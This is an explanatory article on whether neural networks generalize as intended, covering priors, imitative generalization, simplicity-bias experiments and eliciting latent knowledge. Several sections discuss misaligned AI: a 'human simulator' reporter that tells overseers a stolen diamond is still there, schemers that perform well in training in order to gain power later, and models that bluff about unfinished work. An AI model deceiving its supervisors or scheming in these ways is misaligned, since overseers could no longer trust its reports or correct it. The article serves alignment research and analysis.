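# Evidence that neural networks already generalize in human-intended ways

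## What it means for a network to generalize as people intend

A machine learning system generalizes when it handles cases that were not among the examples it learned from. Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, and those rules can give different answers on new cases. A neural network generalizes as intended when it handles new cases by the rule that the makers of its training data had in mind. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users want, disagree about how far networks do this unaided. If networks mostly do, there is less need to build people's sense of what is plausible into the training.

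Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021) illustrates the problem with a network trained to identify dog breeds from photographs. Every husky in the labeled training photographs stands on snow, but some huskies in the photographs the network must label later stand on grass. The network could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf, or that a picture with many white pixels in its bottom half shows a husky. If no other breed stands on snow, both rules fit the training photographs equally well. Even people who could not pick out a husky find the second rule absurd, because they know that a breed's name refers to the dog and not to the ground under it. Barnes guesses that a network's built-in tendencies do not favor the sensible rule.

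The labeled photographs come from the training distribution, the source of the examples that a system learns from. The later photographs come from the test distribution. Huskies on grass are out-of-distribution, meaning they differ systematically from anything in training. Snow is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in training but is not what the label means.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. The classifier was bad by design, to test whether people would notice. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine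 learning course. Ten of the students trusted it at first, but only three did after seeing which parts of each image had driven the prediction. The experiment is poor evidence that networks learn such rules under ordinary conditions, because the photographs were chosen to produce the snow rule and the classifier was a simple logistic regression on features from an early layer of a pretrained network. It is better evidence that most people reject the snow rule once they can see it.

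### The data leave the odds unchanged

Bayes' theorem shows exactly what the training photographs can and cannot do. It starts from the prior odds between two hypotheses, meaning how much more weight one has than the other before the data come in, and multiplies them by how much better the one predicted the data:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(data | dog rule) / P(data | snow rule)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each rule gives 99% probability to the label it picks and 1% to the opposite label, to allow for labeling mistakes. If the training set contains 1,000 photographs of huskies on snow, the dog rule and the snow rule both give their labels a probability of 0.99 to the power 1,000, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1. Photographs of other breeds on darker ground also leave the ratio at 1, as would a million more huskies on snow. Suppose also that people favor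 the dog rule by 99 to 1 before seeing any data, while a network's tendencies favor the snow rule by 4 to 1.

| | Human prior | Network's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds, dog rule to snow rule | 99 : 1 | 1 : 4 |
| Odds after 1,000 huskies on snow | 99 : 1 | 1 : 4 |
| Probability of the label "husky" for a husky on grass | 98% | 21% |
| Odds after one labeled husky on grass | 9,801 : 1 | 99 : 4 |
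| Probability of "husky" for the next husky on grass | 99% | 95% |

One photograph nearly settles whether the dog rule or the snow rule is right, because the dog rule gave its label a probability of 99% and the snow rule gave it 1%. Even a thousand photographs would not help decide between the rules if both gave each label the same probability.

The table allows only two rules, but in real training a large network can also represent "white ground means husky, except in this one picture". That rule fits all 1,001 photographs, so only a prior counts against it. Ordinary training also doesn't compute odds between hypotheses. It produces one set of weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and so one function. A network's prior is a summary of which functions training tends to produce when several fit the training data.

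### Where a network's prior comes from

This tendency is called inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method arrive at one rule rather than another when both fit the training data equally well. It comes partly from the network's architecture and partly from the training procedure. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out in 2020 that the result depends on details such as whether training favors small weights, functions that gradient descent (the repeated small adjustment of weights to reduce error) finds easily, or functions that still work when parts of the network drop out at random.

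In today's language models, a third source may matter more than either. Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe it in *The Persona Selection Model*, the model learns to predict how documents such as books, news articles, code and web forum conversations continue. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on something narrower, such as dialogues in which an assistant gives helpful answers. Everything the model learned in pretraining is part of the prior for fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between the two, in which they trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Two models that then went through identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. Like the pictures of huskies in snow,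 the fine-tuning data fit more than one interpretation, and the earlier training affected which one the models learned.

*Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, a recent research agenda, poses nearly the same question about language models, asking which policy a model learns by default when several reach a similar loss. (A policy is a way of responding to inputs, and the loss is the measure of error that training reduces.) The agenda uses the term "generalization propensities" instead of "inductive bias" because it focuses on traits such as a disposition to cheat, which are much higher-level than weights and pixels.

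Christiano argued in 2020 that the prior implicit in fitting a neural network is far from what a thoughtful person would believe after studying the same data. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later overview, quotes a description of networks as using the "wrong universal prior". A universal prior gives some weight to every computable hypothesis. With enough data, any two such priors converge on the same predictions, but this guarantee helps little when data are limited and does not cover a change from snow to grass.

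Neural networks need more data than people do, which is inefficient. Christiano argued that this is also a safety problem because, although safe and unsafe systems would both be built from networks, it would affect the safe ones more. A poor prior does the most damage on hard questions, such as whether a plan really leaves people better off. A system that serves people must answer these questions all the time, while one with a simple goal may never need to. Christiano also worried that training might produce a program that predicts well only as a means to some other end. Such a program could stop predicting well where nobody was able to check its predictions.

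### Imitative generalization

Christiano's remedy was to take the prior from people. He called this learning the prior, and Barnes calls it imitative generalization. He built the idea up from simple cases. If there are few labeled data, a person can study them and then label the new cases without a network. If there are too many new cases for that, people can label a random sample of them, and a network can learn to imitate those labels for the rest. The person has then made the step from snow to grass, and the network only has to handle cases from the same source as its training data, which networks do well.

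When there is too much labeled data for anyone to study, people need its lessons in a form they can use. The proposal supplies a text, Z. For the dogs, Z might be a list with a line for each breed: huskies are big and fluffy and resemble wolves, greyhounds are tall and thin, and so on. In Barnes's version, which follows, D is the labeled photographs, x is a photograph and y is its label.

1. People judge how plausible various texts Z are on their face. A network learns to imitate these judgments, which gives Prior(Z). Since few people can put a probability on a page of instructions, they compare two texts at a time.
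2. People look at a photograph x, take some text Z as true, and judge how likely each label is. A second network learns to imitate this, which gives P(y|x,Z).
3. A search procedure looks for the text Z* that scores highest on

   log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y|x,Z),

   where the sum runs over all the labeled photographs in D. As the search moves on to new texts, people judge samples of those as well, and both networks train again, so that neither has to score texts unlike the ones that people judged.
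4. People receive Z* and use it to label a sample of the new photographs. A third network learns to imitate those labels and does the rest.

The score in step 3 is Bayes' theorem in logarithms. The first term is the prior and the second is the fit to the data, so Z* is the text with the greatest posterior probability. With the invented numbers from the table, and counting only the 1,000 huskies, both rules get −10.05 for fit. The human prior adds −0.01 for the dog rule and −4.61 for the snow rule, so the dog rule scores higher, −10.06 to −14.66. Replacing only the human prior with the network's makes the snow rule score higher, −10.27 to −11.66.

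A text can also express uncertainty. In Christiano's example, a text about an epidemic gives a parameter's value as anywhere between 2 and 3. Z then stands for a distribution over hypotheses. The first term becomes a penalty for how far that distribution departs from the human prior (the negative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them). If the fit is averaged over the same distribution, the best Z is the full Bayesian posterior.

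In this scheme, people judge whether an explanation is believable and what it implies about one case at a time. The search finds the pattern in the data, so people never have to. The networks imitate human judgments only on cases like those people have judged, so they never have to apply a rule of their own to an unfamiliar kind of case.

Barnes also considers making Z a neural network with written notes on what its parts detect, instead of plain text. The human prior would then also need to give lower probability to notes that do not match the structure they describe, such as a "husky detector" label on a part that fires whenever a snow detector does, with no contribution from ears, tail or coat. For domains too large for any reader, Christiano imagined Z as something like a library, from which AI systems arguing opposite sides of a question would bring up the relevant passages. Barnes calls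 the scheme more a research proposal than an algorithm, and there are objections to it.

### Honest reporters and human simulators

Dogs are an easy case because anyone can photograph a husky on a lawn and ask a breeder what it is. Christiano was more concerned with questions for which no one can supply the label.

Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) describes an AI system that learns a job, such as making money, while also learning to answer questions about the world. It is trained only on answers to questions that people can answer reliably, in the hope that it will answer other questions just as truthfully. For example, if it bought a stock because it expects a merger, and it expects the merger because executives of the two companies have been talking for a month, it should report the talks. Christiano calls answering truthfully in this way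 the intended policy. He calls the competing policy instrumental because it gives whatever answer scores well in training, and so gives true answers only while true answers score well.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes the contrast precise with an imaginary vault. An AI system guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for the owner to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, computes what the camera will show after a sequence of actions. After some sequences, the diamond is gone but the camera still shows one. The predictor can predict that image correctly only if its calculation somehow includes the tampering, so the information is inside the system. The developers add a second output, the reporter, which uses the same calculation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train it on simple scenes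 in which people can be sure of the answer.

An honest reporter answers with the information that the system's predictions rest on. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the honest reporter finds the diamond's location and translates it into human terms, such as "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country". A human simulator works out what its human supervisor would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer even when the system has better information. In the simple scenes the two reporters agree on every question, so they have identical loss. When the diamond is gone but the video convincingly shows it in place, the honest reporter answers that it is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there.

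This is the husky problem without the easy fix. The equivalent of the husky on grass would be a correctly labelled scene of undetectable tampering, but people asked to label such a scene would get it wrong. Each predictable mistake would also be evidence for the human simulator over the honest reporter, because only the human simulator would reproduce it. At the noise level assumed for the dogs, ten such mistakes would shift the odds towards the human simulator by a factor of 99 to the power 10, or about 10²⁰. Christiano and colleagues set errors of this kind aside for most of their analysis, because the difficulty remains even when the labels are perfect.

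Training could plausibly find either reporter. The predictor has already worked out what is going on, so translating that into words may take little extra computation. But a system whose job involves predicting people can already work out what a person would say, and it may have to learn the translator from scratch.

### Optimism about generalization

Some people disagree with Christiano's complaint and expect networks, or at least capable ones with the right pretraining, to learn the intended policy on their own. Christiano called this view "optimism about generalization" and said that, after seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers, he thought a large fraction of the optimists about alignment held it. He has not dismissed it, and the report on the vault calls it "prima facie plausible" that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer the hard ones honestly.

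The case has become stronger since then, because pretraining on human text gives it a mechanism. To predict an argument, a promise or an excuse, a model has to represent how people use them and what they expect of one another. The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) argues that a model thereby absorbs a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer and how help differs from harm. Later training then only has to select within that prior. Marks and colleagues give a more specific account, in which a pretrained model can simulate many characters and each fine-tuning example is evidence about which character the assistant is. The example gives more weight to the sort of person who would have given that answer and less to others. A shorter statement of the theory, Anthropic's *persona selection model*, adds that the company would not know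 how to train an assistant that is not human-like, even if it tried. On this account, human supervisors already have much of what imitative generalization was meant to provide, because the likely explanations are human ones before fine-tuning begins.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, added two arguments for optimism in a December 2025 talk. The first is that it has not been very hard to make AI systems into reasonable assistants, and people who count every strange episode against the optimistic view should count the uneventful ones in its favor. The second is that a system can generalize strangely on some inputs without doing so on the ones that matter, let alone in a catastrophic way. Image classifiers, for example, make mistakes that no person would, such as taking a subtly altered gorilla for a school bus, yet they handle most unfamiliar pictures decently. This argument lowers the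 standard that intended generalization has to meet. Carlsmith still finds it plausible that AI motivations will turn out alien in some respects, and says that this frightens him.

### Three claims inside the optimistic view

Put together like this, the optimistic view contains three claims, and each could be true while the others were false.

According to the simplicity claim, networks favor rules that have short descriptions or are easy to compute, among all those that fit the data. Theory and experiments that sample networks at random support this claim. But a preference for simplicity does not explain why a network would classify the husky on grass as people intend. Counting white pixels to detect snow is about as simple as a rule for sorting photographs can be, while recognizing a wolf-like dog from any angle is hard, so a network that favored only simplicity would be expected to learn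 the snow rule.

Another claim is that networks favor the rules people would choose. This can be true even when the human rule is complicated, if earlier training has already built the parts. A network that learned what dogs look like from millions of captioned pictures may need only a small adjustment to attach the word "husky" to one kind of dog, so the dog rule is no longer the harder one to learn. The claim can therefore be true of a pretrained network but false of one trained from scratch. It is also narrower than the claim that networks behave like people. Human text is full of flattery, bluffing and cut corners, and the Cosmos Institute acknowledges that models inherit these too. A model that bluffs about unfinished work is behaving in a very human way but isn't following the rule its trainers intended.

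The claim about honesty is that models report what they know where nobody can check. Christiano's worry is about this claim, and the other two do not establish it. "Say what a person would say here" is a short rule that people follow themselves, and it is close to what pretraining on human text rewards. A model could sort every dog correctly, on snow and on grass, and still be a human simulator that follows this rule when asked about the vault. A model could also classify things in quite inhuman ways and report its information faithfully. Ordinary accuracy tests cannot distinguish a human simulator from a faithful reporter, because both give the same answers to questions that the supervisor can answer. An informative experiment needs a question on which the model has better information than the supervisor whose labels trained it, and an experimenter who knows the answer from another source.

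## Theory and sampling experiments on the bias towards simple functions

A neural network usually has far more adjustable weights than training examples, so it could memorize the examples and answer arbitrarily everywhere else. *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) starts from an experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, who gave random labels to the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Networks did not take much longer to learn the random labels than the true ones. Random labels contain no information about new pictures, so these networks had memorized their training examples. Yet networks trained on the true labels do well on new pictures, even without the usual techniques for discouraging memorization.

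Classical learning theory doesn't explain why large neural networks generalize well, because its guarantees weaken as the set of functions a model can represent grows, and for large networks they become useless. Valle Pérez and colleagues proposed instead that far more of a network's possible weight settings produce some functions than others, and that the functions produced by the most settings are simple.

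### Drawing networks at random

They tested this on functions small enough to write out in full. Each function takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no output, so it can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, one for each of the 2⁷ combinations of inputs. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network had two hidden layers of 40 units each, with about 2,000 weights in total, and could represent almost all of these functions.

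The researchers did not train it. They drew all the weights at random, ran the network on the 128 combinations, wrote down the resulting string and started again, up to ten billion times. If every function had been equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never have produced the same string twice. In fact some strings came up again and again. A function's frequency was roughly inversely proportional to its rank, and the curve

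P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (89r),

where r is the rank, fitted well without any adjustable numbers. This curve gives the commonest function about one draw in 89. If it holds all the way down, the probabilities span some 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can measure only about the first ten of those. The rest is extrapolation.

The common strings were also the simple ones. The standard definition of simplicity here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints a given string. A very short program prints 128 zeros, while a string from 128 coin flips usually needs a program about as long as itself. No algorithm can compute this length for every string, so researchers use stand-ins. Valle Pérez and colleagues mostly used one based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which reads a string from one end and cuts it into "words", each of which runs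 on for as long as it copies something earlier. A string with a lot of repetition needs few words. For a string of n digits, the measure is

K = log₂(n) × (words reading forwards + words reading backwards) / 2,

except that a string of only zeros or only ones gets log₂(n). With 128 rows, log₂(n) is 7, so a function that always answers 0 has a complexity of 7. A function that copies its last input produces 010101..., which splits into three words (0, then 1, then one long copy), so its complexity is 21. A function with a complexity of 84 needs 12 words.

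No function that came up often had a high complexity on this measure. The result does not depend on one compression algorithm, because probability also fell as complexity rose when the researchers measured complexity by the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, or by how readily the output changes when an input does.

### Why common functions have to be simple

Valle Pérez and colleagues connect this pattern to a bound that Kamaludin Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for a wide range of input-output maps:

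P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, and K(f) is the approximate complexity of f. The constants a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound on a function's probability, and 30 extra bits lower it by a factor of about a billion.

To see why, suppose a function turns up at least once in every 1,024 draws on average. At most 1,024 functions can be that common, because probabilities add up to 1. A program could therefore specify the function by describing the network, listing all the functions at least this common, and giving the function's position on the list, which takes 10 bits. So the function's complexity is at most 10 bits plus the bits needed to describe the network and the listing procedure. A function that is hard to describe can't be common,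 because any common function has a short description of this kind.

This argument puts a ceiling on the probability of complex functions, but a simple function can still be rare. It shows what form a bias must take if there is one, not that one exists. It also requires that the map from weights to functions be easy to describe compared with the functions themselves. That holds for large inputs, but describing the network to a computer could easily take more than the 128 bits needed to specify a function of seven inputs, which would make the bound uninformative. At that size, the evidence comes from the sampling. Another condition rules out maps that mostly produce strings like the digits of π, which a compressor can't shorten although a short program prints them. Valle Pérez and colleagues call this perhaps the least understood of the conditions.

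In a setting closer to ordinary practice, they drew random weights for a four-layer image network and recorded how it sorted 1,000 photographs into two classes. Again, the more probable sortings were simpler, this time measured by how few photographs lay close to a boundary between the classes.

A second theorem connects the bias to accuracy on new cases:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

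Here ε is the expected error on new cases, m is the number of training examples, and P(U) is the probability that random weights fit all of them. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For an image network trained to sort 10,000 handwritten digits into two classes, the bound was 13.4% and the actual error was 2.3%. That bound corresponds to a P(U) of around 10⁻⁶²⁰, far higher than the probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ that coin flips would match all 10,000 labels. For photographs, the bound was 48.5% and the error was 32.0%, so the bound is loose but ranks the two tasks correctly. When the researchers corrupted more of the labels, P(U) fell by many orders of magnitude and both the bound and the error rose.

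### Whether training follows the same odds

The theorem above assumes that training reaches each function that fits the data with probability proportional to its prior probability, as if we drew random weights until some fit. In practice, training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step and might reach quite different functions.

Valle Pérez and colleagues ran their first check on the seven-input network, using 118 of the 128 rows as training data. The odds matched fairly well for two training methods, although plain stochastic gradient descent (which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples) did not reach zero error on this task, so they had to use variants instead. The match was considerably worse when they assumed a narrower spread of random weights.

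Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made the comparison on a larger scale. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images and stopping when it classified them all correctly. Then they recorded its answers on 100 further images. They did this a million times from different random starting weights. A network this flexible could fit the training data perfectly and still give any of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets of answers on the 100 further images.

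One could measure how often each set of answers would arise without gradient descent by drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that fit all 10,000 images. That would take far too long, so the researchers approximated the random networks with a Gaussian process, which matches them exactly when their layers are infinitely wide. They drew a million samples from the Gaussian process too.

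| | Gradient descent | Random-weight approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs or samples | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Average error on the 100 images | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| Share made up by the 913 sets of answers that both produced | 97.70% | 99.96% |

The same few tens of sets of answers made up 90% of the total for both methods. The two methods' probabilities for these common sets typically agreed to within a factor of ten, while the average probability across all possible sets is 10⁻³⁰. Only about one in 10²⁵ of all possible sets has three errors or fewer, so finding such sets this reliably requires an enormous bias. Agreement was similar, though sometimes looser, for film reviews, radar data and images of clothing, and for several variants of gradient descent. The choice of variant and the batch size made small differences, and the researchers attribute most, but not all, of the bias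 to the network's structure.

This is strong evidence that gradient descent isn't the main reason why networks avoid memorizing. But the experiment is limited as a test of intended generalization, because two networks count as the same function if they give the same answers on 100 test images from the same source as the training data. In the husky example, a network that had learned about dogs and one that had learned about snow would count as the same function as long as every test husky stood on snow. The experiment can show that training avoids rules that fail on images like those in the training data, but it can't distinguish between rules that differ only on new kinds of images.

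### Turning the bias down

A critic could accept all this and still doubt that simplicity is what makes networks generalize, since some other property might cause generalization and also tend to accompany simplicity. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues concede that earlier work was open to this objection because it could not change the strength of the bias much, and they found a way to do so.

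They returned to the functions with seven inputs, now using networks with ten layers of 40 units. Each unit turned the sum of its inputs into an output using an S-shaped activation function called tanh. In these networks, the bias towards simplicity weakens as the spread of the random starting weights increases. The researchers trained networks with spreads of 1 and 8 on 64 of the 128 rows until they made no errors, from 1,000 different starting points, and tested them on the other 64 rows. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any 64 rows. A learner that picked among these with equal probability did no better than chance on the remaining rows.

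On simple targets, the network with the stronger bias made far fewer errors than the one with the weaker bias. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both did badly on very complex targets. The researchers estimate that even the network with the weaker bias gave the simplest functions a probability about 10²⁵ times the average. That wasn't enough for it to generalize well, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K.

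Even such a large bias can fail to make simple functions likely overall, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 2²⁰ functions of complexity 20 and 2¹⁰⁰ of complexity 100. If a function's probability is proportional to 2^(−K), where K is its complexity, the two groups have the same total probability. If it is proportional to 2^(−K/2), each simple function is still 2⁴⁰ times as probable as each complex one, but the complex group as a whole is 2⁴⁰ times as probable as the simple group. A network with this second prior will nearly always start from a complex function. In the experiment, the strongly biased network had almost the same total probability at each level of complexity, because the bias almost exactly cancelled the growth in the number of functions.

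The researchers also discarded every function above a set complexity limit. As they raised the limit past the complexity of the target function, the unbiased learner's error grew in proportion. The strongly biased network's error hardly changed, because its bias already meant that it rarely chose complex functions, even without the limit.

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), the preprint of this study, extends the test to handwritten digits and photographs. Spreading the starting weights more widely and adding layers made networks with tanh units more inclined to complex functions and less accurate on new images. These systems were too large for the full calculation, so the argument for them rests on their resemblance to the small system.

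### The bias comes from the design

Future neural networks won't necessarily be biased towards simple functions, because the bias depends on particular components. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured the complexity of random networks with many different designs. The most important component was the ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Networks of ReLUs stayed simple however deep they were and however large their weights. With tanh or sine units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, and residual connections, which let signals skip a layer, also favoured simplicity. Multiplying signals with one another, as the attention layers of language models do, favoured complexity. Width made no difference. The researchers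 also built a network with no preference between smooth and jagged functions, and it was practically useless.

In a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) adjusted the shape of the activation function until networks using it generalized as well as possible on a given task. For image classification, starting from a ReLU led to a smooth variant that is already widely used, with little gain in accuracy. But when the network had to give its answer for the same images as a number instead of a category, a much more irregular activation function did clearly better. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, but networks with learned activation functions matched them. A single learned function used for all 22 arithmetic-like tasks reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLUs.

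These results fit the theory that a network does well when its bias matches the task. They also suggest that the match looks so good because, as Teney and colleagues point out, researchers found today's components by trial and error, largely on image tasks, and kept whatever worked.

Most current language models are transformers, which use attention to relate each part of a text to the others. Even before training, transformers have some bias towards simplicity. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, random weights and had it generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens (units of text). The sequences were fairly repetitive, and how repetitive they were depended on the activation function, much as in simpler networks.

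Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers with plain layered networks on parity tasks. In these tasks, the label depends on whether certain input bits contain an odd number of ones, and the network has to learn which bits count. Longer inputs make the rule harder to find. Transformers showed the stronger simplicity bias. They coped better with wrong labels than plain networks did, but they were worse at learning long parities, and had trouble even when these predicted the label well and data were plentiful. The comparison is rough, since the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings. Paren notes that the result on wrong labels agrees with a separate 2026 study by Peters and colleagues.

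In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the same method as for activation functions to look for better transformers, replacing the main nonlinear parts with learned curves. The altered transformers learned toy tasks such as addition two to three times as fast, but most of these gains did not carry over to other tasks, where many of the altered designs did worse than the standard transformer. On English text and computer code, the gains were small but carried over much better. Standard transformers thus seem to suit language fairly well, but arithmetic much less well.

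### From "simple" to "intended"

Experiments so far support a bias towards simple functions in common network designs. This bias helps networks generalize as people intend only when the intended rule is the simple one, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee.

The no-free-lunch theorem shows why good generalization can't be guaranteed without assumptions about the world. Suppose a learner has seen 64 of the 128 rows, and every way of filling in the other rows is equally likely to be correct. Each unseen row is then a coin flip, whatever the first 64 rows contain, so every learner gets half of them right on average. A bias towards simplicity loses on complex targets whatever it gains on simple ones. Learning can still work in practice because the tasks that people care about are not a uniform sample of all possible functions, but a bias can only be good for some class of tasks. The success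 of networks so far shows that their bias suits the tasks people have tried, but most of those tests used more data of the same kind, so they don't show that networks will generalize as people intend when the kind of data changes.

How simple a function is also depends on the language used to describe it. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a string, and that length varies with the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the complexities of a string differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between them. Mathematicians can ignore the constant when strings grow without limit, but someone choosing between two particular rules can't ignore it. Under a prior of 2^(−K), a difference of 10 bits means odds of 1,024 to 1, and a translator can easily take thousands of bits.

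Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the snow rule takes 200 bits in a language of operations on pixels and the dog rule takes 20,000. The prior then favors the snow rule so strongly that no reasonable amount of ambiguous data will overturn it. If the language also has a built-in command for recognizing each kind of animal, the dog rule takes perhaps 20 bits while the snow rule still takes 200. The odds become 2¹⁸⁰ to 1 in favor of the dog rule, though both languages define legitimate simplicity priors.

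The same problem affects the measures in the experiments. The Lempel-Ziv complexity of a function with seven inputs depends on the order of the rows in its truth table, even though reordering them doesn't change the function. Paren lists at least half a dozen definitions of simplicity from the literature and finds no consensus. Some define a function as simple if its boundary has few straight pieces, others if it has low frequencies or if a small model can learn it. Paren expects most of the definitions to agree outside carefully constructed cases. They disagree on parity, which one can explain to a person in a sentence but which is provably hard for standard methods to learn from examples.

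The 2026 study by Teney and colleagues gives an even plainer example. One task was to repeat a sequence of symbols, with 2 to 10 symbols in training and 16 to 20 in testing. Few instructions seem simpler to people than "repeat this", yet a standard transformer trained from scratch failed completely on the longer sequences. Its training data fit both "repeat the input" and many rules that work only up to ten symbols, and it didn't learn the rule that people would choose. Changing the architecture helped but did not solve the problem.

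The optimistic view needs the simplicity results, but they are far from sufficient to support it. They explain why networks learn rules instead of storing examples, but give no reason to expect a network that starts with random weights to learn human rules. A preference for simple functions can just as well lead a network to rely on a spurious cue. The better hope is that pretraining changes the language in which simplicity is measured, so that concepts people use become short to express. Almost none of the evidence above bears on this, because random weights contain no human concepts. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge something similar in the preprint, writing that recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases "well beyond just simplicity".

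### Predicting by way of an agent

Christiano's worry about programs that predict well only as a means to some other end rests on an argument about universal priors. A classic universal prior gives longer programs less weight. A program that predicts our observations might describe the world's laws and starting conditions, or it might describe a reasoning agent that wants to predict those observations for its own reasons.

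Christiano thinks the second program can be the shorter one, even though it seems less direct. Drawing a random program is not a very good way to guess what the world is like, and a reasoner can do better before seeing any data. For example, it can consider only worlds where someone exists to ask the question and their decisions matter, which excludes the overwhelming majority of programs. It can also think about which kinds of law are plausible, instead of accepting whatever an arbitrary programming language makes short.

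Let D be the number of bits needed to specify the observations directly, A the number needed to specify the agent, and R the number the agent would need to specify the observations, given its better prior. Specifying the observations through the agent takes fewer bits if A + R < D. If D is 1,000, A is 200 and R is 700, the saving is 100 bits, which favors the agent by odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. More data of the same kind won't expose the agent, since it predicts that data correctly too. Christiano's remedy is to start the system with a prior as good as the agent's, so that going through the agent saves no bits. This is part of what he hoped to get from a human prior.

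He said it was unclear how serious the problem is in practice, but he thought there was a reasonable chance it would matter. The experiments on random networks can't settle this, because a network with 2,000 weights is too small to contain a reasoning agent. The theory also doesn't fully match real networks, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs, whereas a network has to produce each output in a fixed number of layers. An agent that first works out what the world is like and then what to say about it would use many of those layers. Language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer have more room for this. So the argument has some force for large models, but it needs a premise about how much computation the agent requires, which a universal prior leaves out.

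### Counting schemers

Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines the related question of whether present training methods will produce schemers, which are models that perform well in training because they expect this to help them gain power later. The counting argument for expecting schemers is that only fairly specific goals make a model perform well in the way its developers intended, while an enormous variety of long-term goals would give it a reason to scheme. Among the models that score well, there are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training might be expected to produce one. The simplicity argument is that, with so many goals that would motivate scheming, some will be simpler than the intended goal, and training favors simplicity.

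Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the counting argument to a literal count. In his version, there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless somebody gives a reason against it. He also suspects that a schemer's goal would be only slightly simpler to represent than the intended one, because a capable model already has the concepts that the intended goal requires, and he notes that scheming requires extra reasoning. He put the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for models that have goals and are sophisticated enough to scheme.

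Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) with a parallel argument whose conclusion is plainly false. A network that generalizes has to do something specific on new data, while one that has only memorized its training set can do anything. There are many more functions of the memorizing kind, so by the same reasoning training should nearly always produce one, but it doesn't. Belrose and Pope argue that it is a mistake to treat possibilities as equally likely just because one can list them, since the answer then depends on how one draws up the list. They also reject the count's assumption that a model has a separate compartment that could hold any goal. In their view, talk of goals summarizes what a network does, so one cannot hold its behavior fixed and ask which of countless goals is inside. They put the probability that scheming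 emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

The sampling experiments support the first part of this reply. The learner that gave equal weight to all 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fitting its 64 rows performed at chance, and real networks did much better. Treating all functions, or all goals, as equally likely will therefore lead to bad predictions about training.

But the same experiments show that we should instead weight each function by the share of weight space it takes up, which may or may not favor schemers. The simplicity argument is an attempt to estimate that share. It fails if Belrose and Pope are right that goals are not separate parts with their own description length, but the failure of memorization doesn't refute it. A memorizer does badly on new, ordinary test data, while a schemer and a model with the intended goal would both do well. By the definition Mingard and colleagues used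 in their digit experiments, the two would count as one function. Nobody has measured how much weight space each takes up in a large pretrained model, so neither the 25% nor the 0.1% is based on a measurement.

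## Experiments in which the training data fit two different rules

The experiment on handwritten digits could not distinguish between rules that agree on ordinary test images. To tell two rules apart, researchers train a learner on examples in which two cues always agree, so that a rule based on either cue predicts every label. Then they test it on cases where the cues point to different labels, as with the husky on grass. Because both rules fit the training data equally well, the learner's answers on the conflicting cases show which rule its inductive bias favors.

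Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, give a simple way to score such a test. Let h₁ and h₂ be two rules that each answer 0 or 1. They agree on every training example and disagree on every test case. The score for h₁ is

h₁-accuracy = (test cases on which the learner answers as h₁ would) / (all test cases).

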